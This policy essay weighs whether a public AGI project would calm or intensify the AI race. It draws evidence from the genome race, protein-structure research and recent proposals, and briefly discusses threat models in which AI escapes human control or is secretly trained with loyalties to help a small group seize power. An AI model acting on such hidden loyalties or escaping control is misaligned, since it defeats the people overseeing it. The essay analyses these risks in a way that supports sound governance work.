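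The same formula applies to equipment. During the genome race, the maker of the sequencing machines could hardly keep up with orders, so delivering a machine to one side often meant a delay for the other. A public AI project would need advanced chips, which come from factories that take years to build, and researchers who have trained very large models. If the project started suddenly, it would probably get most of its chips and researchers at the expense of companies.

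A public project that drew researchers and chips away from the companies would slow them, but it might hardly change when the technology arrives, because the same people would still be working toward it with the same chips. How much the companies cut corners would depend on whom the project hired. If it recruited mainly safety researchers, the companies might become less careful without slowing much.

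### Genes that only Celera had sequenced

The genome race was only a loosely controlled comparison of open and proprietary research, because both sides bought the same machines and Celera used public data, though *Academic medical centers as innovation ecosystems to address population –omics challenges* describes it as a kind of "controlled" experiment. Thousands of genes were handled differently during the race, so comparing genes gives much better evidence than comparing the two sides.

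Celera sequenced some genes before the public project did. For up to two years, scientists could get these genes only on Celera's terms. Each gene became freely available once the public project sequenced it too. The economist Heidi Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared these genes with others that had been public from the start. She counted later papers linking each gene to a disease or trait, and checked whether anyone had developed a genetic test based on it. Celera's genes had 20 to 30 percent less later research and product development, and the gap remained after the restrictions ended.

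The main objection is that Celera's genes may have been less interesting to researchers. Public laboratories had often started with regions of DNA they already knew contained disease genes, so the genes they had not yet reached might have attracted less research anyway. Williams adjusted for differences between the genes and also followed the same gene before and after it became free. Research increased after the change, which would be hard to explain if lack of interest were the only cause.

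The loss to science as a whole may have been smaller than 20 to 30 percent, because biologists who avoided Celera's genes could work on public ones instead. If they did, the restrictions changed which genes scientists studied more than how much research they did. A delay in developing a test for a disease would still matter to people who have it.

Williams compares Celera's restricted genes with genes that were free from the start. But without Celera, many of the same genes would have remained unsequenced until the public laboratories reached them, so scientists who could pay for early access may have been better off than without it. The result is therefore evidence against restricting access to a discovery, not against letting a company join the race. The restrictions ended within two years only because the public project continued, so the result is also good evidence for keeping a public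 competitor in the race.

### Why gene patents had less effect

Bhaven Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, found that gene patents had little effect on average on later research or product development, even though a patent also gives its owner exclusive rights.

They first showed that patented genes were already more valuable than other genes before anyone patented them, so a simple comparison of the two groups could hide real harm from patents. They therefore compared genes in successful American patent applications with genes in applications that failed. They also used differences in strictness among patent examiners. Applications are assigned to examiners largely by chance, so two similar genes may end up with different legal protection. They found no important effect of patents with either method.

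Surveys of people who work with genes have had more mixed results. *Continental drift?*, a study of European genetic testing laboratories, cites a 2001 survey in which 53 percent of American laboratories had decided not to develop or perform a test because of a patent. Other American studies found that patents rarely hampered research. Sampat and Williams measured the average effect across genes, which could be small even if a few patents with aggressive owners stopped many laboratories from offering particular tests. The US Supreme Court removed much of the problem in 2013, when it ruled in a case against Myriad Genetics that isolating DNA is not enough to make it patentable.

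The results on Celera's restrictions and gene patents can both be right, because a patent and a private database restrict different things. An inventor must describe an invention publicly to patent it, so other scientists can read the gene's sequence and decide whether a project is worth a licence. Many academic scientists never ask for one, and patent owners seldom sue them. Celera instead used contracts to control who saw the sequence.

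Even failed patent applications usually become public, so Sampat and Williams were often comparing genes whose sequences scientists could already read. In those cases, they were measuring the effect of legal rights alone. Williams's earlier study measured the effect of restricting the information itself.

Timing may also have contributed, because Celera restricted access to its genes just as biologists were choosing which newly sequenced genes to study. A group that has invested in one gene is likely to build on that work in its next project, so a short restriction at the start can have a lasting effect.

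### How Hill and Stein measured haste

Hill and Stein's study of protein structures provides the best statistical evidence on corner-cutting. Most of the biologists in it worked out a protein's structure by growing a crystal of the protein, firing X-rays at it and building a model that fitted the resulting pattern. Hill and Stein narrowed 128,876 structures from the Protein Data Bank to 20,434 that were the first of their kind.

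Their measure of a structure's promise is its predicted citations over three years. A statistical method chose the most useful predictors from more than 4,000 facts, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and how many papers had already discussed it. The prediction accounts for only about 18 percent of the variation in citation rank, but it does not need to be very accurate, because scientists also have to guess a project's importance before they begin.

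Hill and Stein used dates in the database to measure speed as the time from when a scientist X-rayed the crystal to when the finished structure arrived. They could not measure how long the crystal took to grow, which is often the slowest step, so their results on speed are less certain than those on quality.

They combined three measures of quality. Resolution is the finest detail the X-ray data can show. A test of fit compares the model with data the scientist set aside while building it, about a tenth of the total. The last measure is the share of the protein's building blocks that sit at implausible angles, which usually indicates a mistake. Unlike citations, these measures don't depend on the protein's importance or the scientist's fame.

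Hill and Stein made several comparisons to separate the effect of racing from other causes of low quality. In the first three rows of the table, promising structures are at the 90th percentile of predicted citations and unpromising ones are at the 10th.

| Comparison | Difference in time | Difference in quality, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Promising and unpromising structures | 2.4 months shorter | 0.7 lower |
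| The same, within one scientist's laboratory | 1.5 months shorter, but uncertain | 0.5 lower |
| The same, beyond any difference among structural genomics groups | 4 months shorter | 0.4 lower |
| Human proteins and those of other species | 2 months shorter | 0.2 lower |

The same laboratory did worse work on its promising projects than on its others, so any tendency of careless scientists to prefer promising projects cannot fully explain the lower quality. Adjusting for the size of the proteins, which matters because larger ones are harder to study well, reduced the effect on quality by only about a tenth.

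The comparison with human proteins relies on their medical value. Human proteins were 3.3 percentage points more likely than other proteins to be the subject of a race, yet they were slightly simpler on average. Lower quality is therefore more likely to result from competition than from difficulty. But scientists may treat human proteins differently for other reasons, so this comparison is weaker than the one with structural genomics groups.

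### Public scientists with less reason to race

Publicly funded structural genomics groups deposited about a fifth of the structures in the sample. Their work was about as good as other scientists' on unpromising proteins, but quality differed on promising ones, where other scientists faced more competition. The structural genomics groups spent slightly longer on promising structures than on unpromising ones, while other scientists spent less time on the promising ones.

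The structural genomics groups' work was also of somewhat lower quality on more promising proteins. These proteins may have been harder to study in ways that size does not capture, or the groups may have cared a little about being first. Hill and Stein attribute to racing only the extra decline among other scientists, which is 0.4 standard deviations, or about 60 percent of the total decline. If the public groups were also racing a little, the true effect is larger.

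The structural genomics groups, which had less reason to race, also released their results sooner. On average, they deposited a structure over a year faster after the X-ray experiment than other scientists did. Their proteins were somewhat simpler, but the main reason is probably that they usually did not write a paper, whereas other scientists usually waited until they had a draft ready to submit. Competition made university laboratories hurry, but the wish for credit still made them hold back their data. The structural genomics groups avoided both problems, at least for the proteins they chose to study.

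Hill and Stein also ran an experiment asking 309 structural biologists how they would finish a hypothetical project. They randomly told some that a rival was very unlikely and others that one was almost certain. The second group expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the first. On the study's scale, the second group scored only 3.4 percent lower on planned checks such as repeating experiments and reviewing computer code, although it scored 5 to 10 percent lower on the most demanding checks.

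This result supports a causal effect but suggests that scientists can save a lot of time while giving up few checks. They might work longer hours or put other projects aside. Respondents may also have been reluctant to admit, even anonymously, that they would skip a check. Only about a tenth of the biologists whom Hill and Stein contacted completed the survey. A larger version of the survey, with 8,237 scientists in several fields, found that competition shortened projects in every field and reduced planned checks in most.

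### The cost of doing the work twice

A rushed protein structure can be good enough to show roughly how the protein works but too poor for designing drugs. By one common standard, drug designers need a resolution of 2.5 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) or better. About 35 percent of the structures from scientists outside the structural genomics groups did not meet that standard.

Later work closed about three-quarters of the quality gap, as Hill and Stein found when they replaced each first structure with the best version deposited since. But the best version came an average of 4.1 years after the first. It was also expensive, because improving a structure usually means growing a new crystal and starting again.

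Hill and Stein estimated that redoing a structure costs $120,000. They counted between 18,963 and 54,816 repeats since 1971, depending on how strictly they defined a repeat. The total cost is therefore $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion. With other assumptions about the cost per structure, the range widens to $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion. For comparison, the American part of the Human Genome Project cost about $3 billion.

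The estimate assumes that scientists would not have needed these repeats if nobody had raced. Some would surely have been worth doing anyway, since X-ray equipment and software improved greatly over the period. But the total also leaves out delays to drugs and other research that needed a better structure. The billions therefore give only a rough indication that the waste was large, and are much less reliable than the estimated effect on quality.

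Structural biologists once avoided this waste through an informal custom in which a scientist who had grown crystals of a protein would announce it, and others would usually leave that protein alone. Rivals could still compete over the uncertain step of growing the crystal, but the winner had time to build a careful model. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer. Some journals now try to reduce the penalty for losing by considering a paper even if a rival has just published the same discovery.

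### What applies to a race with few competitors

The evidence for crowding in comes from settings where companies kept most of what they could earn from a successful product. A drug company could patent a medicine that built on NIH research, and an aerospace company could sell aircraft that used technology from a defence contract. A public AGI project that gave away a finished system would reduce what companies could earn from their own. The results from medicine and defence therefore apply better to public research on general methods, or to contracts with AI companies, than to a public laboratory that tries to build AGI before those companies do.

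Scale is another difference. In the NIH study, $10 million was about a quarter of a typical research area's annual funding. A serious public competitor to frontier labs would need billions, and would be much more likely to run into the shortages that Goolsbee describes. An average over thousands of grants or proteins is also a poor guide to how three or four frontier labs would behave, since one lab's decision to hurry or withdraw could change the whole outcome.

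Celera's restrictions have a closer parallel in AI than patents do. A company that sells the use of a model but keeps the model itself private controls access to information, as Celera did, whereas a patent holder has to publish. Williams's study therefore suggests that private AI models will lead to less outside research than open ones, and that a public project could help by releasing a comparable model. But more people can misuse an open AI model than a gene sequence, so the gain in research alone would not show that releasing the model was wise.

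Hill and Stein's account of rushing applies only if competitors agree on which goals are valuable and finishing second carries a real penalty. Both are probably true of AGI. Quality must also come from steady work, so that less time means a worse result. This is plausible for testing an AI system and fixing the faults that testers find. If safety depends instead on a theoretical breakthrough that might not come, a few extra months will help less reliably.

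Biologists hurried even when the stakes were modest. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found that teams that lost a race to publish a structure were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish at all. They were nearly 20 percent less likely to reach a top journal, according to an article from iSchools, which also reports that 877 structural biologists greatly overestimated both how likely they were to lose such a race and how much losing would hurt them. AI companies compete for far more money, and their fears may be exaggerated too, so they could face much stronger pressure to cut corners.

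But a biologist who publishes a poor structure runs little personal risk, while a company that causes an AI catastrophe could be among its victims. Larger stakes therefore strengthen the reasons for both haste and caution, and the protein data don't show which would have more influence.

The structural genomics groups are the most encouraging evidence for a careful public project, but they differed from the university laboratories that rushed in that they lost little by coming second. Public funding doesn't explain the difference, since many of those laboratories also depended on government grants.

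## Arguments for and against a public AGI project

Most proposals for a public AGI project appeared between 2023 and 2025. Writers often name them after programmes such as the Manhattan Project or CERN, the European physics laboratory, but the names are a poor guide to what would happen to today's AI companies. One plan would give the companies contracts, while another would shut down their most advanced work.

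### What the proposals would do with the companies

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a bipartisan body that advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. This was the first of ten key recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). Under the proposal, Congress would fund multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The secretary of defense would give AI supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority in federal contracting, so that suppliers fill those orders first.

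Under this plan, the government would mainly be a buyer. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed it, told Axios (2025) that it would have to work through contracts with companies, as he said the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had. The Commission left the details to the executive branch, so the companies might merge or keep competing. Another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, suggested faster permits for data centres, according to ThePrint. A year later, the Commission's top recommendation was instead a new federal body for economic statecraft, The Tribune reports in *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*.

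In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, former AI company employee Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that the leading American labs will merge under government direction by 2027 or 2028. He expects them to do so more or less voluntarily, perhaps through a joint venture with cloud companies, and a few hundred core researchers to move to a secure site. Aschenbrenner presents this mainly as a forecast, but he also thinks it is the only sane option.

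Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a single project for the whole world. Member states would forbid anyone else to train a model with more than a set amount of computing power; they suggest $10^{24}$ operations. Companies could still build narrow AI systems. The consortium would start with models about as capable as those of 2023 and build stronger ones only after proving these safe. *Taking control* (2023) presents the consortium as a replacement for a race between corporations. Miotti has since become more cautious, and in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) calls for a ban on superintelligence.

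In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who previously worked at OpenAI, argues for a "CERN for AI", a partnership that would grow into the leading project. A few companies and countries would first build secure chips and data centres together, then collaborate on safety. Only after that would they pool their resources to push AI well beyond human level and share the benefits with the world. One company might commit 1 percent of its computing power, a second would match it, and the first would then raise its commitment to 3 percent. The companies would survive, but the most capable systems would eventually come from the shared project.

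Other plans would make governments shareholders, as in Intelsat, the satellite consortium. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar proposed a version for AGI in 2025. Bostrom (2025) explains in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that Intelsat's members voted roughly in proportion to their investment and use of the system. The Soviet Union still set up a rival network, Intersputnik. An AGI project on this model would need a separate agreement to stop companies and countries from competing with it.

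Bostrom prefers to keep AGI development in private companies and open their ownership to the world. Foreign governments and citizens could buy shares, perhaps up to 20 percent for any one country. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them. Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one company or several. If there were only one, the government could hold back its competitors or let it buy them.

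Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, propose an open, civilian programme modelled on Apollo, whose peak spending would be equivalent to about $100 billion a year in today's economy. The programme would fund safety research, shared data, energy, education and technical approaches that companies neglect. Companies would continue their work, with the government providing money and infrastructure.

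The argument has continued in 2026. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* says that oligarchs should not control a weapon of mass destruction, while R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* opposes government control or ownership. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that comparisons with nuclear weapons are misdirecting AI policy. The CERN label is now also used for plans that do not involve building AGI. *A CERN for AI-assisted science?* (Koukoulopoulos, 2026) calls for scientists to create a joint institution, after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

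### Why a merger might calm the race

If a government merged the competing companies, they would no longer have to skimp on safety to keep up with one another. In most of the formal models, having fewer labs reduces the danger.

Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and colleagues at Forethought expect that merging companies into a single project would improve safety less than it seems. Teams inside the project may still compete with one another. Regulation could restrain several companies without merging them. Competition can also improve safety, since companies have reason to scrutinise each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

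Aschenbrenner doubts that regulation could keep up. He expects AI to start improving itself so quickly that officials would have to make life-or-death decisions from ambiguous data while the situation changed every week. Forethought lists failed regulation as one way its conclusion could be wrong. The value of a merger therefore depends heavily on how well the government would regulate separate companies, but a government that regulates badly might also run a single project badly.

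Having fewer projects could help even if nobody raced. If each of five projects has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.95^5$, or about 23 percent. But this calculation holds only if the projects fail independently. If they all use similar methods, one hidden flaw could affect every project, and the total risk would be much closer to 5 percent. A merged project might also be riskier than any of the five if it moved faster.

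#### Time to pause

Brundage and Aschenbrenner both hope that a merged project would get far enough ahead to slow down when safety required it. Brundage adds that a small project could not catch up with a very large leader even if it ignored safety completely.

Whether a merger would lengthen the American lead would depend on how China responded. Suppose American companies would reach AGI in 24 months and Chinese companies in 30, a lead of six months. A merger that cut the American time by a quarter, to 18 months, would double the lead to 12 months. If China then merged its own projects and also cut its time by a quarter, it would reach AGI in 22.5 months, and the lead would shrink to 4.5 months. With these timelines, the American merger would lengthen the lead only if China cut its time by less than a fifth.

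Even a longer lead would not give the United States more time in total. If China would still arrive after 30 months, the United States could take up to 30 months without losing, with or without a merger. Merging would let it do the early work faster and save the spare months for the end. Forethought thinks those months are especially valuable because, in the period between human-level and superintelligent AI, AI first threatens human survival and safety work can achieve the most. But if China sped up and arrived after 22.5 months, the United States would have 7.5 fewer months.

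Theft could wipe out the lead, because anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, has the model without having trained it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND report that found companies might be unable to keep out well-resourced governments without state help. Aschenbrenner considers this almost sufficient reason for a government project. Forethought replies that the government could protect several companies too, and that a single project might attract earlier and more serious attacks. But if several companies have similar models, a thief needs to breach only the least secure one, so a single project has an advantage if officials cannot enforce a common security standard.

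#### Pooled computers and people

Today the best security engineer and the best safety researcher may work for different companies, and neither may work for the one with the most dangerous model. Brundage argues that pooling would put such people on the same project. It would also combine computing power, which the project could use to test models and automate safety research.

Brundage also expects pooling to speed up AI development once the partners move on to capabilities. No frontier company has most of the relevant computing power, and each has discovered some methods that the others lack. The computers used for safety research could also then be used to train stronger models. Brundage accepts this because the security and safety work would come first. The plan's caution therefore depends on the partners' willingness to finish that work before moving on, and a partner worried about an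 outside rival would have a reason to move on early.

A very large international project would absorb a lot of talent and chips, but Bostrom doubts that any version feasible today would be big enough to leave its rivals far behind. To get a monopoly, governments would also have to ban competing projects, as Hausenloy and colleagues propose.

#### Taking out the profit motive

A company earns money by releasing a product before its competitors, so it may release one too soon. A public project that sold nothing would not have that incentive. Brundage also argues on moral grounds that neither a company seeking profit nor a country seeking its own advantage should develop the most dangerous systems alone, because superhuman AI would put everyone at risk.

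But public managers can want to win for reasons other than profit. The genome project's leaders hurried although they had nothing to sell, and the Commission describes its programme as "racing to and acquiring" AGI. Removing the profit motive helps only if the motive that replaces it is weaker or the rules are stricter. An international project with a safety mandate might meet that condition, but a national project that Congress funded to beat China probably would not.

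### Why it might intensify the race

The main argument that a public AGI project would speed up the race is that China would respond. Chinese leaders would take a large American project as a sign that Washington considers AGI decisive for national power. They would not want to depend on American restraint, so they would merge or expand their own projects. American officials would then cite the Chinese expansion as a reason to go faster.

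Forethought says the overall effect of a merger on the race between the United States and China is unclear, but its best guess is that the race would intensify. China might also try to slow the United States down by blockading Taiwan, which the chip supply depends on, or by trying harder to steal models.

One objection is that China could not speed up much because it lacks advanced chips. Shortly before the Trump administration took office, Brundage thought that the West had a large but shrinking advantage in computing power. Chessen and Martell reply that China could use more of its older chips, use them more efficiently and draw on its strength in building power plants. China planned 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035. The United States might therefore start a construction race that it would lose.

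Supporters also say that China will race whatever Washington does. Aschenbrenner expects it to launch a formidable project once the technology looks close. This weakens the argument that an American project would provoke China, but such a project could still make the Chinese one larger or earlier. Kuiken told Axios that the United States should assume China may be further ahead than it looks and should not wait for intelligence agencies to confirm it. Acting on that assumption would be sensible if a late response would be disastrous and an early one harmless, but it is worth waiting for better information if an early response could provoke the race it is meant to win.

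The United States has entered races on mistaken assumptions before. Scientists started the Manhattan Project because they feared a German atomic bomb, but Germany decided against a full-scale effort in June 1942, and the Americans carried on. In the late 1950s, American officials expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years. In 1961 they learned that it had about four, while the United States had about 40. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek plainly compete in AI today, so a mistake would more likely be about how fast they were moving, or whether the Chinese government planned a crash programme.

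Openness might make a public project less threatening to other countries. Chessen and Martell recommend presenting the project as peaceful and civilian, and conducting careful diplomacy. Brundage warns that other countries could see a secretive project as an attempt to race ahead, even if its real purpose was safety, and hopes to bring China in after the first stage. Bostrom would let Chinese investors own part of the American companies so that they would gain from American success. He admits that this would not persuade rivals to abandon their own projects, though it might make those projects smaller or less urgent. Owning shares would do little to reassure a government that feared the United States would keep the best models for itself.

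#### More chips, and less freedom to stop

Public money could also speed up the race directly. The DX rating would move AI orders ahead of others, and Helberg's faster permits would let new data centres open sooner. Chips would be scarce at first, but over several years guaranteed contracts would encourage manufacturers to build more factories, and everyone racing toward AGI could then train larger models.

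Forethought points out that a merger might make it politically harder to slow down, even if it increased the lead. If Congress had paid for the project to beat China, the project's leaders would have trouble explaining why they were giving up part of their advantage. Public deadlines can also make it harder to slow down, as they did with the airship R101.

A government can order a whole national project to stop, whereas a company that stops alone may only let its competitors overtake it. Aschenbrenner argues that separate Western labs would have to coordinate before they could use any of their lead to work on safety. The leaders of a single project could therefore pause more easily, but they might also have more reasons to continue.

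#### Tegmark's "suicide race"

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, rejected the Commission's recommendation the day after it was published. In *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (2024), he argues that a system better than people at every kind of thinking would also be better at AI research, so it could rapidly improve itself. He says nobody knows how to control such a system and a race leaves no time to find out, so even the winning country would lose control of it. Instead, he wants the United States to build "Tool AI" for particular purposes, such as health care, science and defence.

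When Axios asked about loss of control, Kuiken acknowledged risks but mainly said he would rather see AGI in American than Chinese hands. That answers Tegmark only if the winner can control the AGI it has built. Similar reasoning leads the players in Tan's model into the "suicide region".

Tegmark's argument depends on his confidence that nobody will solve the control problem in time. Hastings-Woodhouse treats the problem's difficulty as unknown and notes that Anthropic's estimate ranges from very easy to impossible. If the problem is easy, finishing first could be very valuable. If it is hard, Tegmark is right about the race, but his objection applies to private companies as much as to a public project. It is a reason not to build AGI yet, and it could even support a public monopoly created to keep anyone from building it too soon.

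### Whether merging would slow research

Some critics think Forethought's analysis overlooks the most important effect of merging companies into one project, a large slowdown in progress. Several companies try different ideas and copy whatever works, whereas a single project's managers may fund one approach and leave little money for the others. A single project would also be more bureaucratic, as Forethought itself expects.

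Critics cite nuclear fusion as an example. In the 1960s scientists were testing many kinds of fusion reactor, but public funding later concentrated on the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped device that uses magnets to hold hot gas. The critics think this stopped researchers from finding better and cheaper designs. Others reply that funding became concentrated because fusion was hard, and that new magnets, materials and electronics made today's start-ups possible.

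The Manhattan Project, often cited as a counterexample because it was centralised and fast, is poor evidence that merging several busy companies would speed them up. Hardly anyone had been spending money on an atomic bomb before the project began. Aschenbrenner mentions that the physicist Enrico Fermi at first received only $6,000 for his research. The project is good evidence that a government can start developing a neglected technology.

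A slowdown could be good or bad for safety. If a merger lengthened the American timeline from 24 to 30 months in the earlier example, the United States would have six more months to prepare but no lead over China. Safety research might also slow. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that more research groups would probably make faster progress on safety, and suggest that their consortium could be a small network of laboratories.

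### Concentrated power

Forethought's best guess is that merging the Western AGI projects would do more harm than good. It is more concerned about a single project giving a few people too much power than about the effect on the speed of the race.

A merger would remove the companies best able to spot wrongdoing by a competitor. It would also remove the commercial pressure to sell the best systems to outsiders, so the project could keep them for itself. The government would have only one project to supervise and would become more closely connected to its developer. A small group with access to far better AI than anyone else might then be able to seize power. Forethought is especially worried about secret loyalties, in which someone trains an AI system to serve a particular person without others noticing.

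Aschenbrenner has similar fears but draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks a chief executive with a superintelligent system might be able to overthrow the government, and he trusts courts, elections and military tradition more than a company's board. Bostrom is less reassured by public control. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew of the Manhattan Project, and Harry Truman did not learn of it until he became president.

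Brundage would separate where AI is built from who decides how to use it. Governments and the public would help set the rules, and randomly chosen citizens might make some of the decisions. Forethought agrees that good design could help, for example by letting many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them. But a monopoly has no competitors pushing it to keep selling access, so its leaders could change that policy. Forethought asks what would stop a project with that much power from ignoring its checks and balances.

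The answer also depends on whether misaligned AI or concentrated power is the greater danger. Forethought's writers put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, which they say is lower than many people's estimates, and they have not modelled how the two dangers compare. Someone who thinks AI is much more likely to escape human control could accept their other points and still favour a merger, on the grounds that it matters which humans hold power only if humans keep it.

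Forethought also does not accept that a merger will happen anyway. Rising training costs may reduce the number of companies, but the market can support at least two companies as long as AGI earns more than twice what it costs to develop. The government can also work closely with companies through contracts and partnerships, as it does with makers of military aircraft.

### Making a central project safer

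Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should centralise AGI development, but asks what would make such a project less dangerous. She draws on interviews with experts to propose seven safety features, several of which are meant to let the project stop.

Technical staff would report to the leadership at regular intervals, whenever they increased a model's effective computing power (which reflects better algorithms as well as more chips) by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a dangerous ability from an agreed list. In an emergency, staff could use a channel modelled on CRITIC, a system that sends urgent intelligence to the president. Either the staff or the leaders could call a pause, and the project would have to make a positive case for safety before each new stage.

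A board of technical experts would have legal authority from Congress to approve or reject decisions such as training a new model. Separate auditors would check how the project managed its risks. A geopolitics division would follow foreign projects and prepare for crises such as the theft of a model, a military threat or an attempt by insiders to seize power. Other staff would develop ways to verify an international agreement and set limits on AI systems that do AI research.

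The board and the geopolitics division address the arguments about racing most directly. A board with binding decisions could make a pause less dependent on politicians who had promised to win. Better information about China could prevent another race against an imagined rival, provided the division did not have to justify the project's budget. These features would be much weaker if the president could replace the board at will or Congress could overrule it whenever China seemed close.

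### A public lab beside the companies

Many of these arguments assume that the public project absorbs its private rivals. If it competes with them instead, the same arguments can weaken or support the opposite conclusion.

| Argument | Single national project | Public lab beside the companies |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer competitors | Removes domestic rivals | Adds one |
| Pooled resources | Combines chips and staff | Competes for them, unless companies contribute |
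| A lead that allows a pause | Possible if China responds little | A pause lets the companies pass |
| No profit motive | Changes the motive for all frontier work | Changes it in one lab |
| Provoking China | Likely, especially if military and secret | Also possible, but probably weaker if small and open |
| Bureaucracy | Slows the whole national effort | Slows mainly the public lab |
| Concentrated power | Greatly increased | May be reduced by an independent lab |

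In the earlier example with five independent projects, adding a public lab as a sixth would raise the chance of at least one catastrophe from 23 to 26 percent. But a public lab looks better as a check on the companies' power. Its staff would understand frontier AI well enough to notice wrongdoing at a company, and would not depend on that company for their pay. The lab could also sell or give away access to its own systems if the companies tried to keep their best ones to themselves.

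Forethought suggests arrangements between these extremes. Several companies could continue developing AI, but each would need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. This would limit racing without a public lab. Alternatively, one project could do only the basic model training and safety testing, then share models nearly as good as its best with companies that would adapt and sell them. Companies would still compete on products, but there would be much less competition at the most dangerous stage.

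The partnership in Brundage's plan would begin as an entrant in the race and might end as something close to a single project. While its members contributed only 1 to 3 percent of their computing power and kept the rest for their own work, the partnership could improve security and share safety research, but it could not give anyone the breathing room that Brundage wants. That would require the companies to hand over most of their frontier work, and each would be reluctant to do so until it trusted the others to follow.

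## What publicly backed AI projects have done so far

No publicly funded project has yet built an AI model that competes with the frontier labs' models. Existing public efforts provide access to computers, train smaller models or work with the labs as partners. Their record therefore tests only weak versions of the claims that a public entrant would calm or intensify the race. Two private organisations, OpenAI in its early years and the Chinese company DeepSeek, give a better idea of how companies react to a serious competitor that promises openness.

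### The European Future AI Initiative

Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission in Paris on 2 December 2026. According to the Élysée, it combines public computing capacity with private investment to create a laboratory. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) describes the lab as non-profit and puts the private commitments at €800 million over five years. The announced total is over €1 billion, so public computing time presumably accounts for much of the rest. Paperjam's *IA* reports that the governments have not yet settled exactly what each will contribute.

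Most of the announced money is therefore private, and EFAI is public mainly in its computers and political backing. Its openness will depend partly on what the private backers expect in return.

EFAI's several aims could lead it to behave in different ways. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026) describes open research on new kinds of AI, such as models of the physical world. A lab with that aim has good reason to publish. The governments also want to rely less on American and Chinese providers, which would require a European model good enough to replace theirs. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* describes the purpose as fostering European start-ups, and a start-up may want the lab to keep a discovery secret until the start-up has a product.

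EFAI is probably the successor to the European Frontier AI Initiative, a very similar plan that France, Germany and the Commission had already announced. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, supported that plan in *Frontier AI initiative*, arguing that a non-profit could try risky ideas because it would escape the pressure to "release or perish" that commercial labs face. But CFG also wanted the initiative to do security-sensitive research in-house and protect it from theft, which would limit how much it could publish. Under the plan, the initiative would hand successful projects to companies once private investors were willing to pay for them.

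The politicians backing EFAI have not presented it as a way to slow anyone down. At the end of the Paris conference, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, said of Europe's competition with the United States and China that "we want to win this race". He was speaking about European technology in general, and the lab's scientists may see their work differently, but its managers will answer to governments that talk this way. In the economic models, a public project run to win behaves much like a private firm.

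If EFAI discovers a better kind of AI and publishes it, the frontier labs could use the discovery on a far larger scale than EFAI could. EFAI would then speed up the race by sharing knowledge freely, without being a serious contender itself. The lab exists to make such discoveries, though one may be unlikely in any given year.

### Public and private scale

Le Fil IA, a news service with AI-written articles, puts EFAI's computing time at 100 million GPU-hours a year. A GPU-hour is one hour of work by a GPU, the kind of chip most companies use to train AI. EFAI's total equals about 11,400 chips running nonstop all year.

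| Project or company | AI chips | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus, a Swiss public model | 4,096 | Model released in September 2025 |
| EFAI | Equivalent of 11,400 | Due to start in 2027 |
| One European gigafactory | About 100,000 | Planned |
| Solstice, at a US national laboratory | 100,000 | Announced in October 2025 |
| Anthropic's agreement with Google | Up to 1 million | Announced in October 2025 |
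| OpenAI | Over 1 million | Company's forecast for the end of 2025 |

On these figures, EFAI would have about 1 percent as many chips as OpenAI. The chips differ in power, and the companies almost certainly have more of them now than when they gave the figures.

A rough calculation shows what 100 million GPU-hours could do. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can perform about $10^{15}$ operations per second, and a large training run typically achieves some 40 percent of that. A year's allocation would provide

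$$10^8 \text{ hours} \times 3{,}600 \text{ seconds} \times 4 \times 10^{14} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{26}$$

operations. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about $2 \times 10^{25}$ to train GPT-4, its leading model in 2023, and that xAI used about $5 \times 10^{26}$ for Grok 4 in 2025. EFAI could thus train seven models the size of GPT-4 in a year. But if it put everything into one model, it would still use less than a third of what xAI used for Grok 4. Even that assumes the chips are in one place. If they are spread over supercomputers in several countries, they will suit many medium-sized experiments better than one large training run.

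The funding gap is similar. The private commitments come to €160 million a year. At €2 per GPU-hour, the computing time would be worth another €200 million, for a total of €360 million. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent more than ten times as much, about $5 billion, on computing for research and training in 2024. Mistral, the leading French AI company, raised €1.7 billion in a funding round in September 2025.

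Delay widens the gap because the cost of developing a frontier model rises 3.5-fold each year, according to CFG. CFG expected the earlier initiative to launch in the first quarter of 2026, while EFAI should begin work in the second quarter of 2027. At that rate, costs would grow almost fivefold in those 15 months.

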